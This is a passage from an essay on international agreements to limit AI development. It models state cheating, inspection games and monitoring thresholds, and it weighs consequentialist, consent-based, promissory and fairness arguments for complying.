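Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a norm, 2% if everyone complies and 15% if one party cheats in secret. These numbers are invented. They make secret cheating worse than an open race because a cheater might hurry, avoid outside testing and be unable to ask for help when something went wrong. If *q* is the chance that a party cheats in secret, the risk under the norm, in per cent, is

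2(1 − *q*) + 15*q* = 2 + 13*q*.

This is less than 10 as long as *q* is below 8/13, or about 62%. With a 30% chance of cheating, for example, the risk would be 5.9%, so the norm would remove about two-fifths of the original risk. But *q* is the chance that at least one party cheats. If there are ten parties and they decide independently, *q* reaches 62% when each has only about a 9% chance of cheating.

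A cheater might also use its secret advance to dominate the others. Suppose it would succeed 40% of the time, and domination is half as bad as catastrophe. If certain catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm, the risk of domination adds 20 points to the harm from secret cheating. An open race could also end in domination, so the table's last row adds 5 points for a 10% chance of this outcome.

| What counts as harm | No norm | All comply | Secret cheating | The norm helps if the chance of cheating is below |
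|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe only | 10 | 2 | 15 | 62% |
| Domination by a cheater as well | 10 | 2 | 35 | 24% |
| Domination by a cheater or by the winner of an open race | 15 | 2 | 35 | 39% |

Someone who greatly fears domination will therefore tolerate much less cheating. In the earlier monitoring example, an alarm raised a government's estimate of the chance that its partner was cheating to 44%. At that level, the norm would still be worth having if only catastrophe counted, but not in either case that includes domination. But the 40% figure may be far too high. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into military domination, given how much also depends on factories, energy and alliances. Halving the figure to 20% would raise the limit in the middle row from 24% to about 35%.

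The result depends heavily on whether one secret project is more dangerous than an open race. If secret cheating carried only an 8% risk of catastrophe, perhaps because the cheater had few chips and no new foreign models to copy, the norm would reduce the overall risk no matter how likely cheating was. Better detection could also make cheating less likely, an effect that models of deterrence are meant to show.

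### Secret breaches

The numbers are relevant to whether states should adopt a norm, but a state that has adopted one may still find a chance to break it unnoticed. The philosopher Brad Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, distinguishes two theories that differ on what the state should then do. Act consequentialism, in its usual form, permits an act only if no alternative would have better expected consequences. Rule consequentialism forbids an act if it breaks the rules whose widespread acceptance would have the best expected consequences.

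Hooker gives the example of an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early. Nobody saw her leave, and telling the truth would cause tension. If lying has the higher expected value, then under act consequentialism she should lie. Hooker writes about individuals, but by the same reasoning a state would have to go ahead with a secret training run that really had better expected consequences than compliance.

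Act consequentialists can reply that officials should follow the rule without calculating each time, because officials judge their own projects too kindly and a discovered breach would do great harm. Hooker says that nearly all consequentialists recommend rules for everyday decisions. But for an act consequentialist the rule is only a guide, so keeping it is still wrong when a secret breach really would have better expected consequences.

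Case-by-case calculation also damages trust before anyone cheats. Hooker argues that if people expected others to break promises whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, they would put little faith in promises and put a lot of resources into protecting themselves. States in that position would probably prepare their own breakouts. A rule consequentialist can therefore condemn the secret run even if it would turn out well.

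Critics call rule consequentialism incoherent because it evaluates rules by their consequences but requires people to follow them even when breaking them would have better consequences. Hooker replies that the theory can be justified by how well it fits people's considered moral judgements, without starting from a commitment to produce the most good. That reply doesn't help an official who supports the norm only because it saves lives.

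Hooker's version of rule consequentialism also includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters. It permits breaking a promise when nothing else would avert a disaster, but not merely to achieve a slightly better result. For AI, this exception could be dangerously wide, because a government might describe almost any secret project as protection against a rival's. An agreement would need to specify what evidence of an emergency is enough.

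David Lyons objected that rule consequentialism can unfairly require people to make sacrifices for a rule that others ignore, even when those sacrifices do no good. As Hooker reports, Derek Parfit answered a later version of this objection by proposing that the best rules must work well at different levels of acceptance, and that one such rule would be not to make sacrifices that do no good at all. This rule would release a state from its limits only if its restraint achieved nothing, and the estimates of China's lag suggest that American restraint would often achieve something.

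Hooker judges rules at a fixed level of acceptance below 100%, so that they have to allow for people who do not follow them. Hooker and Fletcher, in *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, compare this with Michael Ridge's proposal to judge rules across all levels of acceptance. The choice can determine whether an AI norm is judged better than no norm. Suppose, as a rough analogy, that a fixed level corresponds to a 10% chance of cheating. Using the figures that include both kinds of domination, the norm then has an expected harm of 5.3 points, against 15 without it. Averaged equally over every chance of cheating from zero to 100%, its expected harm is 18.5 points, which is worse than having no norm.

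A norm could pass both tests if it released the other parties from their limits when cheating became likely. If they returned to an open race once the chance of cheating exceeded 39%, the average harm would fall to about 12 points. This assumes they could estimate that chance correctly.

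## How much detection it takes to deter cheating

Whether a state cheats depends partly on how likely it is to get caught. A simple model compares what the state could gain by cheating with what it could lose.

Suppose cheating gains a state *G* if monitors miss it and costs the state *L* if they catch it in time. Both amounts are relative to what the state would have had by complying, and *L* includes any benefits it loses because the agreement collapses. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected gain from cheating is

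(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

A state expects no net gain from cheating if the probability of detection, *p*, is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is its gain if it goes undetected and *L* is its loss if it is caught. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 10/30, or one third. Monitoring could therefore miss two violations out of three and still deter a state that cares only about its expected gain. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for arms control treaties.

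| Gain from undetected cheating | Loss on detection | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

A ban on superintelligence may be close to the last row, because a government might expect to gain enormously from being the only one to have it.

Detection deters cheating only if it happens within the response window. In the earlier example with a one-year window, the chance of that was 30%, just short of the one third needed. With a six-month delay in responding, the chance fell to 16%, and the loss if caught would have to rise from 20 to about 51 to deter cheating.

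False alarms raise the threshold. If a false alarm has probability *α* and costs a compliant state *F*, Avenhaus's condition becomes

*p* ≥ (*G* + *αF*)/(*G* + *L*).

With a 10% false-alarm rate and a cost of 10, the threshold rises from 33% to about 37%.

Arms control officials have objected that such models treat states as potential cheats even after they ratify a treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating.

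### The inspection game

Inspections cost money, so inspectors also have to choose which ones are worth doing. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the study of this problem to work on arms control in the 1960s. Melvin Dresher analysed an early version for the RAND Corporation in 1962, and Michael Maschler extended it in 1966.

In the simplest version, an inspector decides whether to inspect while the other party decides whether to cheat. Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and always reveals cheating. An undetected violation lowers it by 12 and one caught in time lowers it by 2, so a timely catch is worth 10. The other party's gain and loss are again 10 and 20.

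| | Party complies | Party cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | Inspector −1, party 0 | Inspector −3, party −20 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, party 0 | Inspector −12, party +10 |

If the party always complied, the inspector would save money by staying away. The party would then start cheating, the inspector would come back, and the party would comply again. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, both sides act unpredictably. The inspector inspects one third of the time, which makes the expected gain from cheating zero. The party cheats 10% of the time, which makes the expected benefit of an inspection (10% of 10) equal to its cost.

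Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs, as *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows for games of this kind. If the penalty rises from 20 to 90, the inspector needs to inspect only 10% of the time, but the party still cheats 10% of the time because the cost of an inspection and the value of catching a violation have not changed. Undetected violations rise from 6.7% to 9% of cases. The inspector's average loss is 1.2 under either penalty because the extra undetected violations cancel out the savings on inspections.

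Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating. If an inspection cost 0.5 instead of 1, the party would cheat 5% of the time.

A higher penalty can also reduce cheating if the inspector receives the money. Avenhaus analyses ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. In equilibrium, the share of passengers the operator checks equals the fare divided by the fine, and the share who dodge the fare equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a fare of €3, a fine of €60 and a cost of €1 per check, the operator would check 5% of passengers and about 1.7% would travel without paying. Doubling the fine would halve both figures. By the same logic, states might inspect one another more willingly if violators had to compensate the inspecting states.

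In 1997, Munich's fines for fare dodging covered only about half the cost of its ticket inspectors, although in the model they should have covered all of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before a check. Weapons inspectors would have the same difficulty if a government could predict their visits.

### Committing to inspections in advance

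In the inspection game, some cheating persists because the inspector would stop inspecting if everyone complied. Maschler's solution was for the inspector to commit to a plan in advance. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than one third of the time, choosing cases at random, and the other party believes this, the other party does best to comply every time. Cheating falls from 10% to zero, and the inspector's average loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.33, all of it from carrying out inspections. With commitment, a higher penalty also helps, because the inspector can inspect less often and still deter all cheating.

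The announcement has to be credible. Once everyone complies, a finance ministry may well ask why it is paying for inspections that never find anything. A treaty could deal with this by guaranteeing the budget and holding the random draw in public.

*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) shows that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who commits to an inspection procedure and announces it in advance leads the other party to comply, even though false alarms are possible.

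A fixed quota of visits is a weaker form of commitment, because the other party can tell when they have run out. Suppose a treaty allows one inspection in two years, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 20. By von Stengel's formula, the inspector should visit in the first year with a probability of 25%, and otherwise in the second. If the inspector commits to this, the party complies in the first year. But if the visit takes place that year, the party can cheat safely in the second, so there is still a 25% chance of a violation.

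An inspector who instead drew lots each year, with a slightly more than one-in-three chance of a visit, would deter cheating in both years. This would take an average of about two thirds of a visit over the two years, although the treaty would have to allow two visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify a frequency of inspections and a public method of drawing lots instead of a fixed number of inspections.

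It also helps if the party cannot tell when a check has taken place. Avenhaus considers a site that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year and one extra check during it. If the checks make no errors and the party can see the extra one, the penalty needed to deter cheating is at least half the gain from a full year of undetected cheating. If the party cannot see it, a penalty of about 37% of that gain is enough.

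### When punishment falls on parties that complied

States that have to deal with each other for years can punish cheating by withdrawing cooperation. Punishing fairly is harder when they cannot see clearly what the others have done. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high.

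The firms cannot see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm secretly produces too much but also if demand is weak. So they agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all produce more for a fixed period, which lowers everyone's profits, and then return to the agreed limits. A firm considering cheating has to weigh its extra profit against a higher risk of starting a price war.

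If the trigger price and the length of the price war are well chosen, no firm cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they fight the price war anyway because ignoring low prices would give each of them a reason to cheat from then on. In an example by Green and Porter, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in each week without a price war, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The cartel has about one price war a year and spends a fifth of its time in one, although every firm keeps to the agreement. These figures are close to estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

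Suppose the parties to an AI training cap responded to any alarm by suspending the limits for everyone. At the earlier monitoring rates, the chance of an alarm each year is 70% if a party cheats and 10% if nobody does, so cheating makes a suspension 60 percentage points more likely. If each party loses 20 from a suspension, cheating adds 12 to the cheater's expected loss. That is enough to deter cheating that gains 10, even if the cheater keeps the gain. But parties that all complied would still suffer a suspension after about ten years on average. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, cheating would make a suspension only 40 points more likely and add 8 to the expected loss, so a cheater who gained 10 would come out ahead.

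States may be able to do better than the firms in Green and Porter's model, which cannot punish one suspect separately because they all sell the same product at the same price. A government can ask to visit a suspicious site and direct its response at one country. Collective punishment is more likely when the evidence shows that somebody broke the rules but not who.

A temporary suspension of the limits may also become permanent. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports experiments based partly on Green and Porter's theory. Monitoring was key to helping players collude, but their behaviour fitted permanent price wars better than temporary ones. An AI agreement that relied on suspensions would therefore need a clear procedure for restoring the limits, and even then the parties might not trust it.

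### A response window that shrinks

The models so far treat the gain from cheating and the time available to respond as fixed, but both could change during a long pause in AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) combines a model of AI progress with a deterrence game to study how long two rival countries could sustain such a pause. One motivation for the paper is Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that includes a five-year pause.

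In the model, one country leads and the other follows. Their capability is measured on a scale where 0 means that AI can automate machine-learning engineering and 1 means that it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader's capability is *A* and the follower's is *B*, the follower's progress per month is

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × exp(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* × max(*A* − *B*, 0).

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed, *a*, and grows as the country gets more compute, at the rate *γ*. It also grows with *φ*, the help that better models give to researchers. The rest is diffusion, knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, for example through published methods. Diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month, about 10.6% in Gan's main example, and stops when the follower catches up.

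Because diffusion slows as the gap closes, a leader that stops work stays ahead for longer than the length of its lead. A follower whose own research ran at a constant speed would catch up in ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops and *δ* is the monthly diffusion rate. With *u* at 4 and *δ* at 13.4%, a six-month lead would last for twelve months. Gan's main example also has a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time, both based on the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit these inputs, and diffusion then accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

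In an agreed pause, both countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays the same. But they keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause can therefore catch up faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years.

The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting its own work. Suppose the follower begins a secret programme at month 12 and the leader discovers it ten months later. A ten-month detection delay would have been short enough at the start of the pause, but now the follower has already overtaken the leader.

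#### The two bounds

A pause can last only if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept. To calculate these two bounds, Gan assigns each country a value for four outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It cheats and the other side does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

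The values come from assuming that survival is worth 1 and full strategic control is worth 4. The countries split control equally unless one cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and developing subtracts 0.8. Mutual compliance, for example, is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

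If one country discovers in time that the other is cheating, it restarts its own development and both race. This threat is credible because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time (1.0 instead of 2.5). By the formula *G*/(*G* + *L*), the chance of timely detection has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

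Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the monthly rate at which a cheating country is discovered. The chance of detection within a response window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. This minimum is the deterrence bound, and it rises as the window gets shorter.

The participation bound is the most monitoring that both countries will accept. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two bounds are equal when the response window is 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the countries would rather race than accept enough monitoring to deter cheating.

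| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of cooperation after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, cooperation is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing.

At this level of deterrence, a government that cheats anyway would still have a 68% chance of success. The most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start would only lower that chance to 51%. To lower it to 10%, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

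#### What lengthens or shortens the pause

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matching safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Fails from the start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
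| Follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Fails from the start |

Matching safety research means the follower commits to doing as much of it as the leader and lets others verify this. In Gan's simulation, matching reduces the remaining risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third. Cutting the risk by the same proportion in the game makes cooperation more valuable, so cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring.

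If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can hold until month 31.8. After that, a cheater could not catch up before the 36-month pause ends, so this kind of breakout is no longer possible. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a response window of almost 14 months, but they have only 12 when the pause begins.

Countries with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, these countries could at least begin a pause. Limits on new chips should also help, since the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing.

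#### How far to trust the dates

The dates depend on the values assigned to survival and strategic control. Gan says that no evidence guides these values and calls the calibration illustrative. The dates also depend on the leader's own chance to cheat. In the main example, the follower has a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation can fail at month 12.4.

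The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a leader that has stopped. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader resumes work when the pause ends and still reaches the top of the scale first. Overtaking the leader is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it to attack or coerce the leader.

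The results change sharply when Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those from the simulation of AI progress, in which an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than join such a race, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, cooperation is worth less from the start and fails almost immediately at the original monitoring cost.

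Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise. It also leaves out false alarms. Both omissions probably make cooperation look easier than it would be, although repeated renewals of the agreement could make it easier than in the model.

Even when both bounds allow cooperation, the countries may not achieve it. If each expects the other to advance in secret, each does better by advancing too, so mutual racing is also an equilibrium. Monitoring can make compliance worthwhile for a government that expects its rival to comply, but it does not guarantee that the government will expect this.

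## The duty-based case for the same norm

In Gan's main example, when monitoring is only just good enough to deter a government from cheating, an attempt to cheat would still have a 68% chance of success. If the government complies only because it expects cheating to leave it worse off, a small change in its estimates could lead it to cheat. Duty-based arguments offer a reason to comply that does not depend on the chance of getting caught. They concern consent to risk, promises and fairness, and they apply at different stages. People can object to a risk they never accepted even if no state has signed an agreement. The argument from promises applies only once there is an agreement, and the argument from fairness applies only once others are already holding back.

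### Risk without consent

The argument from consent has three premises: continued AI development puts everyone in grave danger, nobody may do this to other people without their consent or some other justification, and the present race has neither. If these premises are true, developers wrong the people they endanger even if no catastrophe follows.

Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge that has started to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, whereas Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whom a new model might endanger. A new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, and nobody can calculate its risk reliably, but the possible loss is also vastly greater. Häggström thinks these differences make the duty of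 restraint stronger. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* makes a similar political complaint, that AI executives praise democracy while deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent.

A right not to be put at risk needs some limit. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, takes up Robert Nozick's question of whether even a slight probability of violating someone's rights violates them. If it did, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town where other people live. Hansson thinks a theory that treats stealing a penny as a violation has no principled way to set a minimum probability, just as it has no principled way to ignore small harms. The lack of a threshold matters a great deal if the risk from AI is one in a million, but little if the risk is really 10%, which is clearly above any reasonable threshold.

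A developer may also object that rivals will build the same system anyway, so its own restraint protects nobody. Hansson replies to this kind of reasoning that people take risks or impose them on others, rather than risks simply existing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of throwing a brick from a high building, either at a person or without checking whether anyone is below. The moral difference between the two depends on the thrower's intent as well as the probability of a hit. On this view, a rival's recklessness does not excuse one's own. But the rival's recklessness still endangers people, and a norm that stops both developers would protect them better than one developer's restraint.

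### If everyone had a veto

If each person has to consent, each person has a veto. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates", in which one neighbour could forbid another to drive and the other could forbid the first to heat a house with coal. With AI, one person who feared extinction could stop a new model, and one patient who hoped for a new drug could stop a pause. Häggström accepts the objection and concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not suit decisions on this scale, because a universal veto would have blocked most technological progress and anything less leaves some people unable to opt out.

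**Fair exchange.** Hansson keeps the right but treats it as a presumption, and asks when other considerations override it. He rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable whenever total benefits exceed total risks, because it would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the profit of people far away. Requiring each person to gain from every activity that endangers her would be too strict, since she gains nothing from a stranger's car journey. But she may gain from a system in which everyone, including her, can drive. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, as when each lives near one factory and buys the products of another. Hansson adds that the exchange must be just, so that a privileged class cannot take most of the benefits while others do the dangerous jobs. His final rule allows people to impose a risk on someone only within an equitable system of risk-taking that works to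 her advantage.

A farmer in a country with no AI company would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else, but she cannot impose a comparable risk on anyone and has no guaranteed share of the benefits. A supporter of rapid development could answer that cheap medicine and tutoring will make her far better off. Hansson's rule would then depend on a forecast of her prospects, much as a consequentialist argument would, but large gains for other people still could not make up for her loss. An agreed cap fits the rule better than an open race does, because each party accepts a limited risk from the others in return for being allowed to impose the same risk on them. But an equal cap does little for a country with no chips, so fairness might also require sharing the benefits.

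Under contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's alternative to actual consent, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Small gains to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's grave loss. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. Scanlon's test favours saving Ann, however many people would get the headache.

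The test is harder to apply when nobody knows whom an act will harm. Johann Frick proposes judging each person's complaint by her prospects before the act. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safer one 8. Frick would choose the riskier vaccine, although about a thousand children can be expected to die. Scanlon originally considered the complaints people would have afterwards, which favours the safer vaccine, because a child who dies has a greater complaint than one who loses the use of a leg.

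Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or disfigure the 25 others, leaving each of them at 9.5 on the same scale. If everyone can see who would die, Frick's test favours sparing that person. If the hostages are hidden in opaque boxes, so that nobody knows who would die, each has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one shot. The average prospect is then about 9.62 with the killing and 9.52 with the disfigurements, so the test favours the killing. By the same reasoning, an AI developer might find its risks easier to justify if it avoided learning whom they threatened. Frick can partly answer this, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would take more than people can reasonably expect.

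Contractualism may not even favour restraint. Suppose, using invented figures, that an open race raises a healthy person's risk of death by 8 percentage points but raises a terminally ill patient's chance of survival by 25 percentage points. On Frick's view, the patient has the stronger complaint even if billions of people face the added risk. Considering complaints after the outcome is known doesn't settle this either, because some deaths are practically certain in the vaccine case, whereas a 10% risk that everyone dies together will most likely kill nobody. A contractualist could reply that endangering a healthy person is worse than failing to rescue a sick one. A norm could also exempt specialised medical systems, which would weaken the patient's complaint.

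Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. People could then object to a reckless training run even if it turned out well. This helps explain what is wrong with a secret run, but it doesn't answer the patient's objection to a pause.

Rawls and Harsanyi asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. In Rawls's version, people also don't know the probabilities, so they choose the arrangement in which the worst-off position is best. This rule might not settle anything about AI, because nuclear war could produce an equally bad worst case without it. Harsanyi's people know the probabilities and choose the arrangement with the highest expected value, which leads back to the consequentialist calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that such imaginary choices help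 with actual risks.

Häggström would replace individual consent with collective consent. He argues that even if superintelligence killed nobody, it would probably disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and that making such changes without clear democratic approval looks like an injustice. He asks for elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says none has been held.

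Existing AI laws are a poor substitute for such approval. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues for an international obligation to regulate AI, these laws deal separately with matters such as privacy and consumer safety and do not address an existential threat. In *Between Duty and Discipline*, Hasib and Eko (2026) find that the EU's AI Act and a UN report commit strongly to human dignity and autonomy but rely on surveillance and statistical risk assessment. They too want decisions to be more democratic and inclusive.

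Developers also cannot assume that the public shares their attitude to risk. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total wellbeing. It also claims that some might risk human extinction for a future full of blissful AIs. Even if that exaggerates their views, developers would still be deciding which risks to accept on behalf of people who might refuse them.

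Voters in one country cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in another, so an American election could not authorise a danger to Brazilians. China holds no competitive national elections, so its citizens could not approve the risk by voting. An agreement among many governments would come closer to collective consent, although some of those governments would not represent their people.

### Promises that nobody can fully check

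A state that signs an agreement makes a promise to the other parties, who limit their own AI development because they rely on that promise. If a promise binds even when breaking it would bring an advantage, a breach is no more acceptable when poor monitoring makes it easier.

International law contains a similar rule. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, makes every treaty in force binding on its parties and requires that it be "performed by them in good faith". Under Article 27, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking a treaty. Good faith also rules out some ways of obeying the words of a treaty while defeating its purpose. A government that helped a company disguise one huge training run as a thousand small ones would be acting in bad faith. It is less clear that a government would be in breach if one of its companies developed a better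 training method, since the parties chose to limit compute and knew that methods would improve.

The legal rule covers treaties, meaning written agreements between states under international law, so it does not apply to the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which has no published text. The United States never ratified the Convention, although it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

The Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, but that rule does not mention economic pressure. A pacing deal that China signed because of Salib's proposed threat to throttle trade would therefore probably be valid. Chinese officials might still feel less morally bound by it than by a deal they had freely chosen.

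Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that when two parties promise to act later and no common power can compel them to keep their word, whoever acts first has no assurance that the other will follow, so any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. States have no government above them, so a poorly monitored AI treaty might seem hardly to bind them.

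But Hobbes added that the suspicion must come from something new, such as a sign that the other party does not intend to perform. A government that knew at signing that its partner could hide a data centre cannot later cite that possibility to excuse its own non-compliance, though a new satellite image of an undeclared site might justify it. Hobbes also held that fear does not cancel a promise, so a weaker prince who accepts a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. The parties can also reduce the danger of acting first by making their commitments in small steps, with each pausing for a few months and checking the evidence before continuing.

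Hobbes also answered a "fool" who asks why he should keep a covenant when he would gain by breaking it. Hobbes replied that people who break their word can remain in a community only if others fail to notice, and they cannot count on that. This is largely an argument about consequences, and it is weakest when detection is unlikely.

Immanuel Kant's argument holds whether or not a violation would be detected. His best-known test is whether a person could will the maxim of an act, meaning the policy behind it, as a law for everyone. A policy of making promises one intends to break fails because, if everyone followed it, nobody would believe promises and making false ones would be pointless.

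In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant forbade acts of war that would make trust impossible in a later peace, such as using assassins, breaking the terms of a surrender or inciting treason in the enemy state. He also held that a peace treaty is invalid if a party secretly reserves grounds for a future war. A state that agreed to pause AI development while planning to continue it in a hidden laboratory would be making a similar secret reservation.

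Kant also proposed a test for public conduct, under which an act that affects other people's rights is unjust if announcing its maxim would defeat its purpose. A government could hardly announce that it would respect a training cap only while others were watching. The test does allow some secrecy, since inspectors can announce that they choose sites at random without saying which comes next.

### Fairness to those who hold back

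The fairness argument is that a government free-rides unfairly on other states if it benefits from the lower risk when they slow their AI work but secretly races ahead itself. Nozick doubted that receiving a benefit is enough to create a duty to do one's share. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, and he denied that someone who had enjoyed the broadcasts must give up a day to run it. A state that never joined an AI agreement could make the same objection, but the objection is much weaker coming from a state that signed and asked others to hold back.

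A state may accept the duty but ask whether it still applies once others have stopped complying. In *What Deontological Bars?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looks for rules that hold even when breaking them seems to promise better results. He tests three candidates on military disarmament. The last column of the table below applies them to a training cap with poor monitoring.

| Rule | Should Ukraine disarm alone? | Must a state keep a cap when it cannot tell whether others do? |
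|---|---|---|
| Act on a maxim that would be good as a general law | Yes, although the result would be disastrous | Yes |
| Do not be the first to defect from a working norm | No, because states do not follow a norm of disarmament | Only if the norm is still working, which is what it cannot tell |
| Do nothing that would be bad if everyone did it, unless others' defection would defeat you | No, because its enemies would keep their armies | Yes, unless secret violations could defeat it |

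One could rescue the general-law rule by making the maxim conditional, for example "disarm if others do". Ukraine could then keep its army. But when applied to the training cap, the conditional maxim would raise the question of how to know what others are doing, as the rule against defecting first does.

Alexander acknowledges that someone who wants to break a norm will always find a sign that it has already stopped working. He says that applying the rule may take common sense, and gives the example of the assassination attempts on Donald Trump, which he thinks do not justify retaliation in kind. Common sense is harder to rely on when the evidence is secret. In the earlier monitoring example, an alarm raised the estimated chance of cheating from 10% to 44%, and it is unclear under the rule whether a norm with a 44% chance of having failed is still working. The parties could decide in advance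 what evidence counts as a failure, and treat the norm as working until somebody produces that evidence.

The rule about defeat makes the size of the violation relevant. Alexander adopts it partly because the rule against defecting first would not stop him from spreading misinformation for a good cause, since others already do. Their misinformation does not defeat him, so the rule about defeat still requires him to refrain. He concludes that losing 10% of his subscriptions to less honest bloggers would not justify an exception, but he does not know what larger loss would, if any. Under a training cap, a state would have to comply despite some cheating by others, as long as it could still catch up within its response window. Under a ban on superintelligence, a single secret project could be decisive, so the exception might apply as soon as a government feared one. The rule would therefore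 protect the ban less than the cap, even though a breach of the ban would be more dangerous.

Alexander's own AI examples are people who support the least irresponsible AI companies and people who campaign for a pause. He thinks a norm against supporting AI companies is already thoroughly broken, so his last rule does not forbid working with the better ones. He notices that the same reasoning would justify becoming a slightly less brutal concentration camp guard. A government that enters an AI race because it expects to be more careful than its competitors faces a similar objection. Fairness to others gives it little reason to stop while nobody else is holding back, but the people it endangers can still object that they never consented.

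### A government's duty to its own citizens

Officials may accept all this and still say that they owe more to their own citizens. Hobbes held that a sovereign's duty is to keep the people safe. If a president believes that a rival is about to gain decisive power, keeping a promise may look like a betrayal of voters.

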